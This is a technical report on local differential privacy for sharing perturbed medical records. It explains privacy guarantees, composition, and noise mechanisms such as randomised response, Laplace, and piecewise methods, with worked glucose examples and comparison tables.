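# Local differential privacy for releasing medical records to train neural networks

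## What local differential privacy guarantees and who adds the noise

In local differential privacy, whoever holds a person's record adds random noise to it before releasing it. The recipient gets only altered records, in which a diagnosis may be wrong or a blood pressure may be shifted by a random amount. A parameter, ε (epsilon), limits how much an altered record can reveal about the true one. Survey researchers have used the basic idea since the 1960s, and Google and Apple have used it to collect statistics from browsers and phones. It appeals to medicine because a hospital could give an outside party a whole set of altered records to train any model it likes.

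In a common situation, a hospital holds a hundred thousand patient records that a company or university group wants for training a neural network. A neural network is a program with numerical settings, called weights, that a computer adjusts over many examples until the program can predict, for example, which patients will return within a month. The hospital usually removes identifiers before sharing the records. In the United States, the "Safe Harbor" standard under the health privacy law HIPAA lists 18 categories of identifier to remove, including names and phone numbers.

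Removing names does not make medical records anonymous. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset by matching dates of birth, sex and postal codes with a public voter register, as the review *Anonymization* recounts. She then mailed him his own health record. According to Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, the same three facts single out 87.1% of the people in the 1990 US census. In children's cancer care, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) notes, a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a service date can together identify a child even after every listed identifier has been removed.

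How much this matters in practice is debatable. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, accept that dated sequences of clinical events are often unique to one patient. But they point out that an intruder must already know something about a patient to identify them, and can identify only one person at a time. They judge the risk very low when de-identified text stays inside a secure data environment. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* makes a similar point about published study tables. An insurer who reads "female, born in 1963, HbA1c 7.2" (HbA1c is a measure of long-term blood sugar) does not know from this which policyholder it describes. Both arguments are sound within limits, but they depend on what the reader of the data knows and what the setting allows. A hospital that sends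 its records away for training controls neither, because it cannot recall the copies or know which other datasets will exist in ten years. These limits explain the interest in a guarantee that holds whatever the recipient knows.

### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined differential privacy in 2006. The original form, which computer scientists now call central, assumes a trusted party that holds everyone's true data and publishes only a noisy result, such as a count or a trained network. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M, the mechanism, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

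Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Pr is the probability over the mechanism's random draws, and e is approximately 2.718. When δ = 0, the inequality means that adding or changing one person's data can raise or lower the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data.

The local form applies the same test to a single record. Let x and x′ be any two records a patient could possibly have. A mechanism satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of outputs,

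Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

*What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes a local mechanism as a differentially private algorithm run on a database with one entry. This requirement is much stricter than the central one, which adds a patient's contribution to a total over thousands of others, so a little noise hides it. In the local form, each record needs enough noise to hide it on its own. A healthy twenty-year-old and an eighty-year-old with metastatic cancer must both be able to produce the same perturbed record, with probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

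Local and central values of ε also often follow different conventions. The local definition replaces one record with another, while many central results add or remove a record. Replacing a record amounts to doing both. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the replacement guarantee as roughly twice as strong for the same ε. A network with a central ε of 4 under the add-or-remove convention may have an ε of up to 8 under the replacement convention.

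The local idea is the older of the two. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed that people answering a sensitive yes-or-no question should give the true answer only with a known probability. No single answer reveals the truth for certain, but the surveyor can estimate how common "yes" is in the population. This method is now called randomised response. Accounts of Warner's survey differ. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe people answering truthfully two times in three, which corresponds to ε = ln 2, about 0.7, while Cyffers describes a version with two coin flips and ε = ln 3, about 1.1. Alexandre Evfimievski, Johannes Gehrke and Ramakrishnan Srikant gave a condition equivalent to the local definition in 2003. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues later set out the local model formally and worked out what an algorithm can and cannot learn within it.

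### What ε means to a patient

Suppose an attacker has narrowed a patient's record down to two candidates, x and x′, thinks them equally likely, and now sees the perturbed version. Let p be the probability that the attacker picks x′ when the truth is x, and q the probability of the opposite mistake. Wasserman and Zhou proved that under ε-differential privacy, in the notation of *The Symmetric alpha-Stable Privacy Mechanism* (2023),

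p + e^ε · q ≥ 1 and e^ε · p + q ≥ 1.

Adding the two lines gives (1 + e^ε)(p + q) ≥ 2. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the attacker's chance of error is (p + q)/2, which is at least 1/(1 + e^ε). The attacker is therefore right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time.

Attackers rarely start at even odds. For other starting odds, the second rule is that seeing the output can multiply the odds of one candidate against the other by at most e^ε. The table shows the results of both rules.

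| ε | Highest chance of choosing correctly between two equally likely records | A 10% suspicion can rise to | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 99.6% |

At ε = 1, an insurer who has only the perturbed record to tell whether a patient is HIV positive or negative will be wrong at least 27 times in 100. The blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* calls the numbers at ε = 5 scary, because a 10% suspicion can become 94% certainty. At ε = 10, the bound allows an attacker to be wrong only once in 22,000 patients. A particular mechanism may leak less than its ε permits, but at ε = 10 the guarantee itself rules out almost nothing.

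Cyffers argues that an attacker choosing between only two candidates is the pessimistic case, and that a large ε can reveal less than it seems to. One example is a mechanism that reports one of the 3,790 available emoji. At ε = ln 3, which makes a two-option answer true 75% of the time, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time. Being right 75% of the time would require an ε of about 9.33. The arithmetic is correct, and the argument holds when the attacker knows nothing about the patient. But attackers seeking medical information often know a lot. An employer, a relative or a data broker may know a patient's age, sex, hospital and most of their history, and be unsure about only one thing. That leaves two candidates, so the pessimistic case applies.

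Medical papers often add the second parameter, δ, because Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise cannot meet the strict definition. In the tails of the bell curve, the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit, and δ is the allowance for those rare outputs. A small δ hardly changes the two-candidate test. It raises the ceiling to (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε), which follows from the inequalities in *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013). But even a small δ can allow some records to be fully exposed. A mechanism that releases a patient's record untouched with probability δ and a blank page otherwise satisfies the local definition with that δ and ε = 0. If δ is one in 100,000 and the hospital releases 100,000 records this way, one patient on average loses all protection. Authors should therefore keep δ far below one divided by the number of patients. *Differential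 privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 medical studies and found many with δ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and others where δ was not reported.

The guarantee limits what others can learn from a person's own record, but patients may not expect that it doesn't limit what others can learn from the whole dataset about people like them. If research on the released records shows that smokers cost more to insure, a smoker's premium may go up whether or not their record was in the data.

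Vendors tend to promise more than these guarantees provide. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible. No row of the table supports that promise, and a hospital that hears it should ask for the value of ε and what that ε covers. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), are meant to help organisations judge such claims.

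### Composition and post-processing

It matters what ε covers because privacy losses add up. If a hospital releases several perturbed values about the same patient, with losses ε₁, ε₂, …, the whole release has a loss of ε₁ + ε₂ + …, and the δ values add in the same way. To prove this for two values with δ = 0, note that each mechanism makes its own independent random draws, so the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of their two probabilities. Swapping the patient's record for another changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^(ε₁) and the second by at most e^(ε₂), so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

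This rule, composition, greatly weakens the guarantee for medical records with many variables. Suppose a record has 20 variables and the hospital perturbs each one at ε = 1. The ceiling is 73% for an attacker who wants one variable and has only its noisy value. For the same release, the record-level ε is 20, and the ceiling for an attacker choosing between two records that differ in all 20 variables is 99.9999998%.

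Advanced composition gives a smaller total ε and a slightly larger δ, but only when the individual losses are small. For a thousand releases at ε = 0.01 each, the plain sum is 10, while the advanced formula in Karmitsa and colleagues gives about 1.6 with an extra δ of 10⁻⁵. For the 20 variables at ε = 1, the formula gives about 56, which is worse than the plain sum of 20. Local mechanisms usually use a large ε for each of a moderate number of values, so the plain sum is often the better figure for them.

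Privacy losses add up across all of a patient's records, however the hospital organises its files. They do not add up across patients, so if a million patients each contribute one record perturbed at ε = 1, each patient has ε = 1. A patient with five chest X-rays in the release, each perturbed at ε = 2, has a total of 10. A paper that treats each image as a separate unit will report ε = 2, which is correct for one image but does not bound the patient's total loss.

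Older anonymisation methods have no comparable rule for repeated releases. Under k-anonymity, for instance, each person must share their identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others in the release. Cyffers points out that two k-anonymous releases of the same data can together single people out. Differential privacy's protection also weakens with repeated releases, but by an amount that anyone can calculate in advance.

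The other property, post-processing, means that no computation on a perturbed record can raise its ε, as long as the computation does not use the true record. Let g be any computation and T any set of its possible results. The result g(M(x)) is in T exactly when M(x) is in S, the set of outputs that g maps into T. The definition already covers every set S, so the same ε bound holds for g(M(x)). Training a neural network is one such computation. This property is the reason to perturb records, because the recipient can then train many networks on them, change the design, merge in other datasets, publish the weights or pass the data on without raising any patient's ε above the value the hospital set.

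The condition about the true record is easy to break by accident. If the hospital tests the finished network on its original records and publishes the accuracy, that figure comes from true data and needs its own share of the privacy budget. Releasing perturbed scans with the true diagnosis attached breaks the condition more plainly, because the diagnosis then has no protection. Mohammadi and colleagues are inconsistent on this point in their review. In the theory section, they correctly treat queries to a finished, privately trained network as post-processing that uses none of the budget, but in the discussion they write that repeated queries to such a network use it up, which happens only if the system consults the original records again.

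### Three arrangements that all go by the name "local"

Medical papers use the word "local" for three different arrangements, and they protect patients from different parties.

In the purest version, the patient adds the noise, using a phone app or survey device that perturbs the answer so that nobody else ever holds the true one. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call this the extreme case of the local model, in which people keep their own data and randomise it themselves. This version suits symptom diaries, wearable sensors and questionnaires about drug use, but not a hospital's archive, because the hospital's staff wrote the true records.

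For an archive, the hospital adds the noise. It runs each record through the mechanism separately and sends out the results. The formula and the meaning of ε stay the same, because the local model only requires that each person's data be randomised independently before any other processing. But patients must trust the hospital, as they already do, and the noise protects them from the recipient and anyone the data later reaches. Unlike the phone app, the hospital holds all the true data, so it could train the network itself and add far less noise. Perturbing every record makes sense mainly when the outside party needs the records themselves or the hospital cannot do the training.

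The third arrangement is used in federated learning, in which several hospitals train one shared network without pooling their data. Each hospital trains on its own records and sends only the changes to the weights, called the model update, to a central server that combines them. In one version the server adds the noise. In another, each hospital adds noise to its update before sending it. Mohammadi and colleagues call this federated learning with local differential privacy, where "local" means local to the institution. Each update combines the effects of many patients' records, and the records themselves never leave the hospital. The ε may refer to one patient's record or to the hospital's entire contribution, depending on the paper's definition of datasets that differ by one entry. If it refers to one patient's record, the guarantee is a central one, with the hospital as the trusted party.

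The same review also uses "local" for a few studies that shared perturbed tables and health records, so a search for "local differential privacy" will return accuracy figures from very different situations. According to the review, the studies that shared perturbed data avoid composition accounting. This is true for the training steps, because of post-processing, but the privacy losses from the variables within a record still add up. From here on, this report covers records shared in perturbed form, whether the patient or the hospital adds the noise, and discusses noisy model updates only for comparison.

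Most private networks in medicine are trained with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the natural alternative to perturbing records. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a small change to ordinary training. Whoever trains the network must hold the true records. At each step, the computer picks a random group of records and calculates a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers giving the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the network's error on that record. It then clips the gradients, scaling any whose overall length exceeds a fixed limit C down to length C, so that no single patient can move the weights very far. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, divides by the group size and moves the weights a little way in the resulting direction.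 An accounting procedure tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps. In the paper's example, each step uses 1% of the records, the noise has a standard deviation of four times C, training runs for 10,000 steps and δ is 10⁻⁵. The paper's accounting method gives a total ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run. DP-SGD needs one draw of noise for a whole group of patients, while a local mechanism needs a fresh draw for every patient. With DP-SGD, the outside party receives only the finished network and never sees a record, not even a perturbed one.

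## Adding noise to a single diagnosis or measurement

The simplest release contains one variable per patient, such as whether the patient has diabetes or the result of one glucose test. The designer of a mechanism must prove that it meets the ε limit and know how widely its outputs scatter. The usual measure of scatter is the variance, the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean. The standard deviation is its square root. Each ε below covers only one variable, so a record with several variables must divide its privacy budget among them.

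### Yes or no

*Securing Data with Local Differential Privacy* (Arcolezi, 2024) illustrates the two-coin version of randomised response with the question "Did you test positive for HIV?" The person tosses a coin in secret. On tails, they toss again, ignore the result and answer truthfully. On heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The answer is true with probability 3/4, which gives ε = ln 3.

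For other values of ε, a computer can randomize the answer instead of coins, keeping the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flipping it with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, it keeps 73.1% of answers and flips 26.9%. This satisfies ε-local differential privacy because a reported "yes" has probability p if the truth is yes and q if the truth is no, and p/q = e^ε. The same holds for "no" with the roles reversed.

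Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016) point out in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* that, under randomised response, an attacker choosing between the two possible answers is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), the minimum possible for that ε.

A recipient can still work out how common the disease is. Let π be the true share of patients with diabetes. Patients with the disease report "yes" with probability p and the others with probability q, so the expected share of "yes" reports is

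πp + (1 − π)q = q + π(p − q).

If c of n patients report "yes", solving for π gives the estimate (c/n − q)/(p − q). This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is π.

If 1,000 of 10,000 patients have diabetes and ε = 1, then on average 731 of the 1,000 report "yes", as do 2,420 of the 9,000 without the disease. The recipient sees 3,151 "yes" reports, or 31.5%, and estimates that (0.3151 − 0.2689)/0.4621 = 10% of patients have diabetes. Individual reports are much less informative, since only 23% of the patients marked "yes" have diabetes, and the share is lower for rarer diseases.

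The random flips also make the estimate vary from one release to the next. Each report has a variance of pq, whether the truth is yes or no. Adding up n reports and dividing by n(p − q) gives an estimate with variance

pq/(n(p − q)²) = e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²).

For 10,000 patients at ε = 1, the estimated prevalence has a standard deviation of 0.96 percentage points. If the true prevalence is 10%, about 95 releases in 100 would give an estimate between 8.1% and 11.9%. Halving the error requires four times as many patients.

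### Several categories

Many medical variables, such as blood group or discharge diagnosis, have more than two values. Randomised response for k categories reports the true category with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1). Otherwise it picks one of the other categories uniformly at random, so each wrong category has probability q = 1/(e^ε + k − 1). Any output has probability p or q under any true value, so the ratio of its probabilities under two true values is again at most e^ε. If a category appears in c of n reports, the same formula, (c/n − q)/(p − q), estimates how common it is.

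The chance of reporting the true diagnosis group falls quickly as the number of groups, k, grows. With 32 groups at ε = 1, the computer reports the true group 8.1% of the time and each wrong one 3.0% of the time. For a rare group, the variance of its estimated share among n patients is close to (k − 2 + e^ε)/(n(e^ε − 1)²), which grows with k.

Unary encoding avoids this growth. The computer writes the diagnosis as a row of k positions, with a 1 at the patient's category and 0 everywhere else. It then randomises each position independently, so that the true 1 stays 1 with probability p and each 0 becomes 1 with probability q. Rows for two different diagnoses differ in only two positions, and the worst output changes the probability by p/q at one of them and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) at the other. The mechanism therefore satisfies

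ε = ln[p(1 − q)/((1 − p)q)].

Both positions count towards the total ε. If each position is reported correctly with probability 3/4, each has ε = ln 3, as in the two-coin survey, but the whole row has ε = ln 9.

Many pairs of p and q give the same ε. RAPPOR, the system Google built to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, treats 1s and 0s alike, with p + q = 1. *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Wang, Blocki and colleagues, 2017) derives the pair with the lowest variance for a rare category, q(1 − q)/(n(p − q)²). Writing this variance in terms of q and ε alone and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = 1/(e^ε + 1) and p = 1/2. The one true 1 is then kept only half the time, but the row has many 0s, so false 1s cause most of the error and the whole privacy budget is best used to keep the 0s correct.

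The optimised version has a variance of 4e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²), whatever the number of categories, but it releases a row of 0s and 1s instead of one diagnosis. With 32 groups at ε = 1, a row has about nine 1s on average, and the true group is marked 1 half the time.

The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of an estimated share among 10,000 patients. The last three columns apply to categories that few patients have.

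| ε | Yes/no randomised response | 32 categories, randomised response | 1,024 categories, randomised response | Optimised unary encoding, any number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 8.7 | 49 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 3.3 | 18.6 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 5.0 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

Wang and colleagues recommend randomised response when the number of categories, k, is less than 3e^ε + 2, and unary encoding above that. This threshold comes from setting the two variance formulas equal. Randomised response is better for up to 10 categories at ε = 1, 24 at ε = 2 and 165 at ε = 4.

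With tens of thousands of diagnosis codes, a row with one position per code becomes unwieldy. Optimised local hashing instead picks a random function for each patient that sorts the codes into about e^ε + 1 groups. It applies randomised response to the patient's group and sends the result with the function. The variance is the same as for optimised unary encoding, and the message is much shorter.

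*Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) shows that randomised response is optimal for estimating the shares of several categories, in the sense that no other locally private method's worst-case error shrinks faster as patients are added. Improvements such as choosing p and q well can still reduce the error by a constant factor.

### Laplace and Gaussian noise for numbers

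For a measurement, the classic method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides at a rate set by its scale b. The required scale is b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity. For a single value released locally, Δ is the width of the permitted range, because a patient might have any value in it.

The probability density of releasing y when the truth is x is e^(−|y − x|/b)/(2b). For another possible value x′, the ratio of the two densities is e^((|y − x′| − |y − x|)/b). The difference |y − x′| − |y − x| is at most |x − x′|, which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε, as the privacy limit requires.

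If the stated range for glucose is 40 to 400 mg/dL, then Δ = 360. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise has a scale of 360 and a standard deviation of 509 mg/dL (√2 times the scale). For a patient whose true reading is 110 mg/dL, half of the released values are off by more than 250 mg/dL, 37% are negative, and 48% are above 126, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes from a fasting sample. At ε = 10, the scale is 36 and the standard deviation is 51. Half of the released values are off by more than 25 mg/dL, and 32% of all released values are still above the diabetes threshold.

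Averages are much more accurate than single readings because the noise has a mean of zero and largely cancels out. Over 10,000 patients, the noise in the average reading has a standard deviation of only 5.1 mg/dL at ε = 1 and 0.5 mg/dL at ε = 10.

The stated range matters as much as ε, because doubling its width doubles the noise. The hospital must choose the range without consulting the patients' data, and move any reading outside it to the nearest limit before adding noise. *Local Differential Privacy in the Medical Domain to Protect Sensitive Information* (Sung, Cha and Park, 2021), which perturbs intensive care records, suggests that institutions share the minimum and maximum of each variable. Exact extremes are the true readings of particular patients, so sharing them undermines the guarantee. Limits from a textbook or the measuring device's specifications avoid this problem.

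The mean is harder to estimate when a variable has no natural limit. Duchi and colleagues showed that for variables with bounded variance but unbounded range, the best achievable squared error in the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nε²), compared with 1/(nε²) for a bounded variable. Ignoring constants, these are 1/100 and 1/10,000 for 10,000 patients at ε = 1. Clipping the values at a limit that grows slowly with n and then adding Laplace noise achieves the 1/√(nε²) rate, so by this measure Laplace noise is among the best choices for a single number.

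Gaussian noise needs the allowance δ as well as ε. The standard formula sets its standard deviation at Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For the glucose reading at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives about 1,740 mg/dL, more than three times the Laplace figure, with a weaker guarantee. A hospital releasing one number therefore has little reason to use Gaussian noise, which has an advantage only when many numbers are released together. The formula's proof holds only for ε up to 1, so a study that uses it with ε = 10 has no proof for the ε it reports. Zheng (2025) notes this limit in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* and extends the mechanism to larger values under a different definition of privacy.

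### The one-bit and piecewise mechanisms

Laplace noise has no upper limit, so at small ε a few releases lie extremely far from the truth. Duchi and colleagues proposed a mechanism with only two possible outputs. It works on a value x that the computer has rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The steps are:

1. Round x to +1 with probability (1 + x)/2, and otherwise to −1.
2. Apply randomised response, keeping the sign with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flipping it otherwise.
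3. Multiply the result by B = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), so that the average output equals x.

The privacy proof for randomised response applies because the true value affects the output only through one randomised sign. The variance is B² − x², which is largest when the true value x is in the middle of the range.

A glucose reading of 110 mg/dL becomes x = −0.61 when the glucose range is rescaled to −1 to 1. At ε = 1, B is 2.16, and the mechanism releases either 610 mg/dL, with probability 36%, or −170 mg/dL, with probability 64%. Neither is a plausible reading, but their weighted average is 110. The standard deviation is 374 mg/dL, compared with 509 for Laplace noise. The mechanism does badly at large ε because it can never output a value near the middle of the range. Its worst-case variance on the −1 to 1 scale stays above 1 however large ε is.

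*Collecting and Analyzing Multidimensional Data with Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the piecewise mechanism, which keeps outputs within a limited range while allowing values close to the truth. (This is a different Wang from the one behind optimised unary encoding.) The output lies between −C and C, where C = (e^(ε/2) + 1)/(e^(ε/2) − 1). With probability e^(ε/2)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), the computer draws it uniformly from a window of width C − 1 whose position depends on the true value x. Otherwise, it draws uniformly from the rest of the interval.

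The density has only two levels, one inside the window and one outside, and the first is exactly e^ε times the second. These levels are the same for every patient, so changing the true value can change the density at any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The authors place the window so that the average output is x, and the variance is

x²/(e^(ε/2) − 1) + (e^(ε/2) + 3)/(3(e^(ε/2) − 1)²).

For the glucose reading at ε = 1, the window runs from −337 to 218 mg/dL, inside a full interval of −515 to 955, and the standard deviation is 371. At ε = 10, the window runs from 108.0 to 110.5 mg/dL and contains the output 99.3% of the time. Laplace noise at the same ε has a typical error about 42 times this window's half-width. The smaller error gives the patient less privacy, since the recipient nearly always learns the reading to within 2 mg/dL. An ε of 10 allows this much disclosure, and Laplace noise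 reveals less than the maximum.

The same authors' hybrid mechanism combines the two methods by choosing between them at random, independently of the patient. When ε is above about 0.61, it uses the piecewise mechanism with probability 1 − e^(−ε/2) and the one-bit mechanism otherwise. For smaller ε, it always uses the one-bit mechanism.

The table shows the worst-case variance of one released value on the −1 to 1 scale, using the paper's formulas. Laplace noise has a variance of 8/ε².

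| ε | Laplace | One-bit | Piecewise | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.68 | 5.22 | 4.29 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.72 | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 1.00 | 0.0091 | 0.0090 |

The hybrid mechanism has the lowest worst-case variance of the four at every ε, tied with the one-bit mechanism up to ε = 0.61. The one-bit mechanism has lower worst-case variance than the piecewise mechanism below ε = 1.29 and higher above it. Laplace noise has lower worst-case variance than the one-bit mechanism only above an ε of about 2.3.

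A hospital that knows roughly where its readings lie can choose a mechanism by its variance for those readings instead of its worst-case variance. The piecewise mechanism has its lowest variance in the middle of the range, where the one-bit mechanism has its highest. At ε = 1, the piecewise mechanism already has lower variance for glucose readings between about 107 and 333 mg/dL, even though its worst-case variance is higher.

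### Impossible values and how to repair them

Noise often produces readings that no patient could have. Sung and colleagues give the example of a negative respiratory rate. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, 64% of releases for the patient with a glucose of 110 fall outside the range of 40 to 400. Clinical software and quality checks may reject such numbers, even if a neural network accepts them.

One way to fix out-of-range outputs is clipping, which moves them to the nearest limit. Clipping uses only the noisy value and the published range, so it is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. However, Chen and Hale warn in *The Bounded Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that clipped values pile up at the limits. In the glucose example at ε = 1, 41% of releases become exactly 40 and 22% become exactly 400. Clipping also biases the average. Over many releases, this patient's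 clipped values average 178 mg/dL instead of 110, because the lower limit is closer to the true value and cuts off more of the noise. A recipient who wants averages should calculate them from the unclipped values and clip a separate copy for other uses.

The other repair is to redraw the noise until the result lands inside the range. *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (Holohan, Braghin and colleagues, 2018) shows that this usually breaks the guarantee if the noise keeps its ordinary scale of Δ/ε. About half the draws fall outside the range when the true value is near a limit, and fewer do when it is in the middle. Redrawing therefore raises the density inside the range by a factor that depends on the true value, which can push the ratio of the densities for two true values above e^ε. The paper cites a published classifier that lacked its promised privacy because it added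 Laplace noise to its standard deviations and redrew negative results without increasing the noise scale.

Their correction is a larger scale. It must satisfy

b ≥ Δ/(ε − ln ΔC),

where ΔC is the share of draws that land inside the range for a true value one sensitivity above the lower limit, divided by the share for a true value at the limit itself. Because ΔC depends on b, a computer has to search for the smallest b that works. Suppose a hospital publishes the average glucose of a ward of 20 patients, again between 40 and 400. One patient can move this average by at most 18 mg/dL, so ordinary Laplace noise at ε = 1 needs a scale of 18. The bounded version needs about 29. When ε and the sensitivity are both very small, the scale nearly doubles.

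The one exception is the local release of a single value over its own range. Here the sensitivity equals the full width of the range, so the two values to compare are its limits. The same share of draws falls outside the range at both limits, so ΔC is 1 and the ordinary scale is enough. Sung and colleagues rescaled every variable to lie between −1 and 1 and set the sensitivity to 2, so their bounded mechanism meets its privacy guarantee for each variable on its own without extra noise.

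They used the same mechanism for categorical variables, then randomly rounded the noisy number to a valid category. This is a poor use of the privacy budget. Their misclassification rates fell rapidly to zero only when ε was between 100 and 1,000, whereas randomised response misreports a yes/no variable just 0.7% of the time at ε = 5.

A third approach designs the mechanism so that its outputs never leave the input range. In *Optimal Piecewise-based Mechanism for Collecting Bounded Numerical Data under Local Differential Privacy*, Zheng, Mishra and Hu (2025) searched for the piecewise mechanism of this kind with the smallest worst-case error. The best design again makes values in one window more likely than values outside it. They checked numerically, in 10,000 random cases, that designs with more pieces do no better, but they did not prove this in general. For the glucose reading at ε =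 1, the output falls between 42 and 178 mg/dL 62% of the time.

The next table compares the methods for this patient, whose true reading is 110 mg/dL. The typical error is the square root of the average squared distance from 110.

| Mechanism | Average output, ε = 1 | Typical error, ε = 1 | Average output, ε = 10 | Typical error, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 110 | 509 | 110 | 51 |
| Laplace, clipped | 178 | 165 | 113 | 45 |
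| Bounded Laplace | 197 | 132 | 118 | 43 |
| One-bit | 110 | 374 | 110 | 142 |
| Piecewise (Wang and colleagues) | 110 | 371 | 110 | 12.5 |
| Piecewise within the range (Zheng and colleagues) | 177 | 120 | 111 | 12.4 |

At ε = 10, the two piecewise mechanisms are clearly more accurate than the others and hardly differ from each other. At ε = 1, the methods that stay within the range have much smaller errors, mainly because they keep the output near the middle. A program that released 220 mg/dL, the middle of the range, for every patient would have an error of only 110 mg/dL and reveal nothing about any of them. Adding more patients does not remove the bias this causes.

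At this ε, the mechanism from Zheng and colleagues also prevents a recipient from distinguishing dangerously low blood sugar from normal readings, however many patients the release contains. Its window stops moving once the true value comes close to a limit, so every reading from 40 to about 108 mg/dL produces outputs with the same probabilities.

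## Adding noise to a whole patient record

The glucose reading in the previous section used the whole privacy budget. An intensive-care record may hold 23 variables that share one budget, so a hospital that releases all of them at a record-level ε of 1 has an average of about 0.043 for each.

At that setting, randomised response reports a yes/no variable correctly 51.1% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The Laplace noise added to the glucose reading has a standard deviation of about 11,700 mg/dL, 23 times what it would be if glucose were the only variable released.

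### Splitting the budget or reporting fewer variables

Wang and colleagues, who designed the piecewise mechanism, proposed an alternative to the equal split. Each patient reports only k variables, which a computer picks at random from the d in the record, and each gets a budget of ε/k. They set

k = max{1, min{d, ⌊ε/2.5⌋}},

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 23 variables, each patient reports one variable when ε is below 5, four when ε is 10, and all 23 once ε reaches 57.5. On the −1 to 1 scale, the computer multiplies each reported value by d/k and enters zero for the others, so the average over patients still estimates the true average. The choice of variables does not depend on the record and so reveals nothing about it, and k losses of ε/k add up to ε. The rule covers mixed records too, with the piecewise or hybrid mechanism for numbers and optimised unary encoding for categories.

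The variance of the noise grows roughly as 1/ε² when ε is small, so splitting the budget d ways multiplies the variance of an average by about d². Sampling one variable per patient multiplies it by only about d, because each report uses the whole budget but about one patient in d reports each variable.

The table gives the worst-case standard deviation, in mg/dL, of the noise that the piecewise mechanism adds to the average glucose of 10,000 patients when each record has 23 variables. The values are calculated from the mechanism's variance formulas.

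| Record-level ε | Variables each patient reports under the rule | Budget split over all 23 | Sampling rule | Glucose released alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 96 | 21 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 19 | 7.9 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 4 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.8 | under 0.01 |

For averages, the sampling rule's error shrinks as fast as any locally private method allows. But a neural network must also learn how variables are related, such as whether patients with high creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys) die more often. Below ε = 5, the rule never releases more than one value per patient, so two hospitals with the same averages, one where creatinine predicts death and one where it does not, would produce indistinguishable releases. At ε = 10, any given pair of variables appears together in only 2.4% of the records.

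An earlier method from Duchi and colleagues has a similar gap, although it releases a value for every variable. It randomly rounds each variable to +1 or −1, then randomly picks a row of plus and minus signs. With probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the row agrees on balance with the rounded record, and otherwise it disagrees. With 23 variables at ε = 1, every released value is either +12.9 or −12.9. Reversing every sign in an agreeing row produces a disagreeing row but leaves the product of any two entries unchanged. When the number of variables is odd, that product therefore averages zero whatever the patient's record contains, so the release loses the correlation between any two variables.

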